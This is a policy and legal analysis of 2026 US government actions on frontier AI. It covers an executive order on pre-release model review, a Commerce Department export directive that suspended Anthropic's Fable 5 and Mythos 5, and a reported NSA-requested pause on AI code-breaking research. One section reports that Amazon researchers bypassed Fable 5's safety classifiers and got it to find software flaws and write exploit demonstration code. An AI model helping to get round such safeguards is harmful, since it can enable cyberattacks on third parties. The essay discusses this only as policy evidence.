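On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced its expansion of Project Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful AI models before release. Ten days later his commerce secretary used a different law to require a licence for two models that Anthropic had already released.

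### Executive Order 14409

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, after consulting other officials. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The NSA would therefore judge the danger of models whose abilities its own hackers might want to use.

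The order also addressed the slow repairs that Glasswing had exposed. It gave officials 30 days to form a clearing house with AI companies to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings and decide which to repair first. Officials also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. The final order ruled this out, since its section on frontier models authorised no compulsory licence to develop or release one. But this limit applied only to that section, and a later clause preserved government departments' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

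### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the public could use it. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within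 hours. Like the secrecy order Davida received in 1978, the letter set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issues a public rule. The department had never before used one against every foreign national in the world.

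The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, which was an odd basis for a rule that also covered Canadians. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The same section calls for consultation between agencies and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

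It was also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. The deemed-export rule applies when a company releases controlled technology or source code, but people who use Fable 5 over the internet see only its answers, not its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the department said potential access to technology is not a release. The department's rules also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software on someone else's computers was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

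The department's best answer is probably that a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested another argument, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to carry out a cyberattack. That could justify controls on some answers, but Lutnick had restricted the whole model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after the letter was published, called the legal authority "novel and uncertain".

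The letter also was not subject to most of the usual checks on an agency's decisions. An agency normally publishes a draft rule and considers comments. Security researchers used that process to persuade the same department to withdraw its controls on intrusion software in 2015. But an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment and let courts overturn arbitrary decisions.

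The department did not consult widely inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so officials had to consult less to restrict a product worldwide than to decide whether one customer could have it.

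People can still ask a court to rule that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June because it had lost access to Fable 5 (*Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, The Star, 2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and two other laws, and asked for an immediate injunction (*Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, MLex, 2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. In the 1990s the government had likewise changed its rules before the courts finished deciding the Karn and Bernstein cases.

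### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

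Officials were reportedly also worried about who was using Mythos 5. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the government partly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). This would have been a good reason to remove a partner or improve the company's security, but it does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Fable 5. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the government did not publish one.

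Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, said that the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company's fuller account on 30 June was slightly less favourable to it. It reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The first statement had not mentioned this code.

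Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but if they are right, the order failed the leakage test for the abilities in Amazon's report, because anyone could get those abilities elsewhere.

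The government had a better argument about the abilities the safeguards were blocking. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5, and three weeks before its release Anthropic had said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, so an official could reasonably treat a small bypass as a warning of a larger one.

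Anthropic replied that it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. Outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses, and nobody had found a universal bypass. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow bypass, companies could hardly release new models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which made the government's position hard to defend as a general standard.

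Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was set out in statute, transparent and based on technical facts. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to the lack of a standard and a fair procedure, which made its complaint stronger than one from a company that opposed all regulation.

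### The effects on defenders

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and 126 when SC Media counted them. The signatories included at least 21 chief executives and 26 current or former heads of security. One was Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, who had defended keeping some software flaws secret.

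The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that security teams need the best models to repair flaws before attackers find them, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. It said any regulation should be based on scientific tests and public rule-making, give companies time to fix problems, and be no more restrictive than safety required.

They also wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Zack Korman, the co-founder of a security start-up, complained that the letter contradicted itself, and his complaint has some merit. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little by going without Fable 5 for a few weeks. Fable's safeguards also blocked many legitimate security tasks, and most defenders had never had access to Mythos 5.

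The organisations that had access to Mythos 5 lost more. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose the model. One source said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. But a journalist at the *Economist* reported that, according to an American official, the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos at all. Their permission had come through Project Glasswing.

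Allied governments had less influence over when they would get the model back. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the model had weakened their cyber capabilities, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. The order clearly harmed defenders, but its short duration limited the damage.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) described a longer-term harm. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as free of national borders. A Japanese company advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Neither company could have built its model in response to the order so quickly, so these examples are evidence only of how rivals used the ban in their marketing. AISI's tests put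 GLM-5.2 at about the level of Anthropic's February model, so it was not an equal substitute. But a foreign hospital or bank that had lost a service overnight had good reason to value a model that nobody could switch off.

The ban also affected the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Some of them would have been citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, but the rest could not legally use their own company's models without a licence.

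### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and, according to Fortune (2026), said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Many foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

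Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company considered the blocked work routine defence and warned that the classifier would also interrupt more ordinary programming. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to DW. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models and a share of its computing power. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

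### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic. It had planned to release them widely, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

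No agency had issued OpenAI an order that the company or its customers could challenge. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had also relied on requests, and authors were free to publish anyway. In principle OpenAI could refuse too, but it had just seen the government remove its rival's best product from the market. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler whether officials could compel a company to take part in a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if the companies did not follow the path in the executive order.

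In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order required but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information. Some secrecy was justified, because a public list of test questions could help a developer train a model to pass them or show an attacker what to look for. But that does not justify withholding what the government asked of companies, who would decide, or how a developer could object. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had made their own rules for releasing models public.

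### The First Amendment and AI models

No court had decided whether the First Amendment protects an AI model. Nine months before the order, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that the algorithms used to train and run models are probably protected speech, because people write them, read them and discuss them with colleagues, but that weights probably are not. It compared weights to object code, which instructs a machine, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to another person.

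They based this comparison on the 1999 *Bernstein* opinion and wrote that the judges had rejected the idea that object code is speech. But that panel expressed no view on object code, and the *Corley* court later accepted that it could be speech. Their conclusion about weights is reasonable, but the law is less settled than their comparison suggests.

Lutnick's order restricted the use of a running model. It did not concern the publication of algorithms or weights, because Anthropic was keeping its weights private. Mark and Scher thought that the First Amendment probably protects what people produce with a model, much as it protects other speech that uses a tool, and that readers have rights as well as writers. On this view, Americans who had been using Fable 5 to write had the strongest claim. The order did not name them, but they lost access to the model because Anthropic could not separate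 them from foreigners.

If a court accepted that claim, it would probably treat a licence for access to a model as an administrative prior restraint. Mark and Scher list the safeguards such a scheme needs, the same ones Judge Fletcher looked for in *Bernstein*. The June letter would have fallen well short of them. It set no standard for granting or refusing a licence and no deadline. Anthropic had to apply for permission, whereas the government should have had to justify a refusal, and the export statute limited what a judge could review.

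The government could answer that it was controlling what the model did, regardless of what anyone said with it. Courts do not require these safeguards for rules that ignore the content of speech, and Mark and Scher note that judges have often upheld controls on functional software. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. The government would then have to show that it was serving an important interest, and preventing cyberattacks would easily qualify. Under the *Junger* decision, it would also have to show that the restriction directly reduced the harm, and Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same work would weaken the government's case. The government would have had a better chance if it had relied on the wider abilities that the model's safeguards were meant to block.

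Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, but they expected courts to require new legislation before an agency could run a licensing system. Their view is useful evidence against Lutnick's method because they do not object to his aim.

EFF opposed the order more broadly, arguing that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old limits on encryption software, and that export controls imposed on one company without clear standards are easy to abuse. It also suspected that the order was retaliation. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF said a court had temporarily blocked those sanctions.

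Some evidence supported this suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and officials had not restricted models with similar abilities. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which had no reason to damage a company it had invested in, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI for limits too. Hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. EFF was less convincing when it called finding and exploiting flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model, because AISI had found that Mythos Preview could complete whole attacks that earlier models could not.

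### The charge of licensing in all but name

Critics with very different politics said that the administration had created a licensing system even though its own order disclaimed one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, called it an involuntary system of approval in practice and complained that nobody, including the officials, knew the requirements. The liberal Center for American Progress pointed to the export order, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework, and warned that an administration could use such a system to give its political friends early access. It offered no evidence that this had happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because officials had acted arbitrarily and only after the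 release.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence, so the requirement was formal, not just de facto. This did not breach the executive order, which had left the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged, but it meant the disclaimer protected developers much less than it had seemed to on 2 June.

The administration's defenders could fairly say that the dangers were real. Mayer Brown, which doubted much of the letter's legal reasoning, accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. A government that learns of a serious bypass cannot spend a year writing a rule. Congress had given officials no power designed for this problem, so they used the one available.

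They could also say that the restrictions were brief. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and OpenAI got approval for a broad launch 12 days after its limited one. A Commerce Department spokesman cited this speed in defending the department. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the executive order had a lasting benefit, because a government test that can show when a model crosses a dangerous threshold would be useful to any future system of compulsory review.

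The emergency can justify a fast order, but not withholding the reasons once the emergency is over. In July, officials could have published a summary of their evidence and the standard that Fable 5 had failed and then met. Other developers would then have known what to fix before a launch, and outsiders could have judged whether the government had treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but the government kept the power to impose them again, and Kessler's remark in July suggests that the administration expected developers to keep that in mind.

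## October to December 2026: the NSA and AI code-breaking

On 6 December, VandeHei revealed in Axios the NSA's "secret scramble" to slow AI companies' work on code-breaking. In the same summer that officials restricted Fable 5, the companies had privately briefed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

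### What researchers published

Some AI code-breaking research was public. Anthropic's July attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES each cost about $100,000 in model use, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Neither endangered anyone. The AES attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and needs about 4 × 10³¹ messages chosen by the attacker. On HAWK, the model recovered keys for a small practice version in a few hours on one server. For a larger version, it cut the estimated work of finding a key from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, which is about 4 trillion times less but still far too much for anyone to carry out.

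Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, and they helped check the result. Hengyi Luo separately used GPT-5.6, with little human guidance, to find a weaker attack on the same scheme. Luo's anonymous paper is dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic had kept its attack secret, the designers would still have learned within weeks that their scheme had a problem.

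Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July, hoped that such attacks would give cryptographers real confidence in the problems that survive them, unless AI undermined all the hard problems at once. That worry grew in October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers. *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) quoted a security expert at Johns Hopkins University who warned that "we might lose public key cryptography".

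On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, regular grids of points in spaces that can have hundreds of dimensions. Several post-quantum standards depend on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote in *Fortune* that the new attack in these papers would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The attack did not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, agreed that there was no immediate threat but thought the result too important to dismiss.

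The lattice papers, like the HAWK attack, help defenders because standards bodies can use them to reconsider how much safety margin lattice-based schemes need.

### What the companies withheld

The private findings were different because they concerned encryption that people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their 5 December statement that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Correcting programming errors therefore cannot remove them, so users have to switch to a different kind of encryption. The companies did not name the affected systems.

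Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common form of public-key encryption. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected this remark and a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

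The *Financial Times* reported that the secret findings had prompted the government's warning, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Those findings were a reason to abandon the old encryption. They were separate from the lattice papers, which came out two days before the warning and raised questions about the new encryption.

### The pauses

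The public first heard of a pause on 30 November, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026).

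This looked like a company's own decision until 3 December, when the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had some weeks earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop. The agency also wanted the companies to limit further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. On 6 December Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, also named Google.

| Company | Reported pause | Public response |
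|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a "holding pattern" since October | Did not answer Reuters |
| Google | Work at a standstill since November | Did not answer Reuters |
| OpenAI | Staff told to stop, as reported on 30 November | Declined to comment to The Information; referred Reuters to the joint statement |

The accounts of the NSA's request rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied. But several news organisations reached similar conclusions, and neither the companies nor the NSA had denied the central claim by 8 December.

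The pauses also did not stop all publication. Anthropic published its lattice papers almost two months after its pause reportedly began. The research may have been finished before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption in current use.

### The warning of 2 December

Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA addressed its warning to the owners and suppliers of national security systems, who already faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's list of approved algorithms. The agency wanted them to move faster and to build systems that could easily swap one algorithm for another. The same day, it issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's cyber office. They said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries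 affecting some encryption in use, but that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own moves to stronger encryption.

The government could give useful advice without revealing the flaw because a replacement already existed. A bank can stop using RSA without knowing how an attack on it works. The advice for ordinary users was even simpler. In the EFF article *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) told them to keep their software up to date and called the news a big deal but not the end of the world.

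The secrecy was harder on people who had to plan the change. An organisation with thousands of systems must decide which to replace first, and that choice may depend on which algorithm is weak and how much work an attack would take. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, could have helped them. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) found that NIST had issued only one statement, late on 3 December. The statement named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page.

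Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, also understood that the cryptographers who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. Anyone who spoke publicly risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field. The public therefore had to rely on the NSA, which had been the most useful source of technical information, though Soghoian said many cryptographers mistrust it.

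### The companies' statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the government's warning. They had expected moving their own systems to take several more years, but now planned to finish by the middle of 2027, with the critical ones done sooner. This is some of the best public evidence that the findings were serious, because the companies knew the details and chose to spend money and effort to move faster.

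They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

But they also defended the research. They wrote that testing a model's code-breaking ability before release shows what it can do, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention a pause. Companies that had reportedly stopped this work at the NSA's request were publicly arguing that it should continue, which suggests that they had accepted the request somewhat reluctantly.

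### The rules the NSA was considering

Reuters' sources said that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. They included three restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

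Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something close to the second of these. Luo's attack on HAWK suggests why the agency wanted it, because someone outside the large laboratories had found a real flaw with a model and little guidance. But the same safeguard could have stopped Luo from warning HAWK's designers, unless the company could tell a researcher from a criminal or exempted schemes that nobody used yet. The companies' wording, which covers only "widely used cryptography", would allow such an exemption.

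A first look would give the findings to experts who could judge them. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models for dangerous abilities and handle an encryption crisis. But the agency also breaks codes, and a company that reports a flaw to it cannot be sure whether it will want the flaw fixed or exploited. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, describes a case that damaged trust in the agency. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptographic protections, including its influence over Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

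The NSA behaved better in December. After learning of serious weaknesses, it warned the owners of vulnerable systems sooner than even the companies expected. But a first-look rule without a disclosure deadline would let the agency behave differently next time.

### The missing legal authority

None of the reports identified a law that allowed the NSA to impose these rules. Reuters could not establish how the NSA would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Constantin (2026) noted in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that their scope was also unclear. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) said the NSA's legal authority was unclear, but reported that it had "directed" the companies to limit their work, whereas most other reports described a request.

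Security clearances were an odd tool for this purpose. Private employees often need them to work on sensitive government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no law gave the NSA control over private cryptographic research, and nobody in December 2026 pointed to a newer one. Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA's director a role in deciding which models the government should examine, but the system was voluntary. The Commerce Department had stronger powers over exports and had used them against Anthropic in June. Whether those powers cover research inside an American company is at least as doubtful as whether they covered the use of Fable 5.

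The arrangement did badly on the legitimacy test. The companies received no public order that a court could review, the government published no reasons for the pause, and the researchers who had to stop work had no known way to appeal. Even the NSA's voluntary review of papers in the 1980s gave authors a committee to appeal to and left them free to publish. The government could have fixed this by publishing its rules and their legal basis.

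On 8 December the agency responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services that were targeting their models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not immediately respond to a request for further comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*). It had not said whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial is compatible with the reports, because the agency could have halted one line of research while other AI development continued.

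### Arguments for government control

Sam Altman, whose company had reportedly stopped the work, called cryptography a "huge national security issue" in a podcast broadcast on 6 December and said the government was right to claim the decision about who sees what, and when. He said there was also a practical reason, which was that researchers test new encryption by looking for attacks on it, and those attacks can often work on older algorithms too. Work to strengthen the new standards could therefore produce ways to break systems that people had not yet replaced.

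Altman's agreement carries some weight because he was giving up a choice his company could have claimed. But OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request months earlier, so it had reason to avoid another dispute. A chief executive's consent also does not determine what the government may lawfully demand from researchers who disagree.

In the newsletter article *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported government control because someone had to decide and the government was by far the best equipped. Mowshowitz was less confident about the pause itself, arguing that it might gain between a few months and a year or two but would leave the United States not knowing which systems were about to fail. The companies would also keep training better models, so any later return to code-breaking could produce many discoveries at once.

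Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei, who noted that the laboratories were responsible for their own security. The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause, because spies cannot steal discoveries the companies have not made. Clearances would address part of this risk, since spies can recruit employees as well as break into computers. But the pause did not protect the findings the companies already had, and a thief who stole the models could use them to do the research. Government agencies are also vulnerable, as the theft of the NSA's own hacking tools in 2016 had shown.

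### Arguments for continuing the research

Goldwasser accepted much of the case for caution. She welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thought researchers should responsibly disclose threats to systems in use, giving others time to assess them and respond. But she objected to slowing discovery itself. She wrote that modern cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

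She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. That might make her more inclined to reassure readers about the lattice result, but her argument about research does not depend on it. Her distinction between disclosing and discovering is also useful, because the companies could keep a finding secret while a warning goes out, as happened on 2 December. That warning was possible only because someone had done the research.

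Soghoian was more pessimistic about any control. He expected the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Castro argued that the restrictions could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because fewer researchers would be looking for flaws.

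Mowshowitz replied that governments had restricted some kinds of mathematics for decades and could largely do so again. The American government evidently could stop three companies from doing certain work for a time, which supports his view, but that gave it no control over a laboratory in China. Luo's attack and the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that researchers with similar tools find similar things, which supports Soghoian's view of how long a monopoly would last.

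The restrictions could also fall hardest on foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify non-American cryptographers' research and then bar them from reading it. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and a clearance rule would force the companies to seek exemptions or reserve key projects for American staff. Publicity quickly freed Adi Shamir and his colleagues from a similar order in 1987, but a foreign employee with a secret finding would have much less chance to rally support.

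### What a two-month pause costs

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead, leaving about 30 days.

The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories kept working on code-breaking while the American ones stopped, and that the 90-day gap in general ability also holds for this skill. It treats the pause as complete, although the NSA reportedly wanted a small team to continue. It also assumes that each day of the pause used up a full day of the lead, which is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic could resume with better models than it had in October. The 90-day figure is at the short end of the estimates. Others range from AISI's four months for some security tasks to Mowshowitz's guess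 of about 12 months for code-breaking, and by those estimates the same pause would have used between a half and a sixth of the lead.

The length of the lead also matters because a pause protects new discoveries from theft but does not delay a rival who makes them independently. If the companies had findings by the start of October, a rival 90 days behind could have reached the same point by the end of December. Anthropic and OpenAI expect that replacing their own encryption could take until June 2027, so they would need a lead of about nine months to finish before a rival caught up. The lead would have to be longer still to protect most other organisations, since *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* estimates that they take years to change their encryption.

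## How far the comparison holds, and the proposals for who decides now

In 2026, both opponents of government limits, such as EFF, and supporters, such as Mowshowitz, appealed to the history of cryptography. The comparison is useful, but several things have changed in ways that affect who is well placed to decide.

### What has changed since the cryptography controls

Encryption protects the person who uses it. Someone who used PGP in 1991 might frustrate an investigator but could not use it to open anybody else's files, whereas someone with a model that writes exploits can break into a stranger's computer. Campaigners in the 1990s could argue that every new user of encryption made one more person safer. That argument is weaker for hacking tools, because every new user is also a possible attacker.

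The contrast is less sharp for code-breaking, which the NSA also tried to keep out of print. Deavours's article on how the Poles solved Enigma is closer to the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld than PGP is. The main difference is who publication would harm. In 1980 Inman feared that the NSA would lose intelligence about foreign governments. A practical attack on today's encryption could expose bank customers and hospital patients, so the public has a stronger interest both in keeping the method secret and in knowing that it exists. Wallerstein saw part of this in 1982, when he wrote that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering data in business computers. Strong encryption was one defence, so too much secrecy about ciphers could harm national security.

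A model that runs on its developer's own computers is also easier to take back than a paper. Nobody could recall Merkle's work after Gilmore posted it in 1989, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. Pierce's case for reviewing papers before publication is therefore weaker for such models, and officials have less need to examine every one in advance.

But switching off a model does not undo an attack or erase the code that users have saved. No one can switch off an open-weight model, which is as hard to recall as a published paper. Switching off a hosted model also cuts off defenders at the same time as attackers, as NSA staff reportedly found in June.

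The government used to know more than the researchers, as it did about public-key cryptography, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses and briefed the NSA. Officials who act without the developers' evidence can easily misjudge a danger, as they may have done with Fable 5. Companies also need information that the NSA has and they lack, such as which foreign governments rely on a weak cipher and what those governments' spies are trying to steal.

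### The 1982 conditions applied to AI

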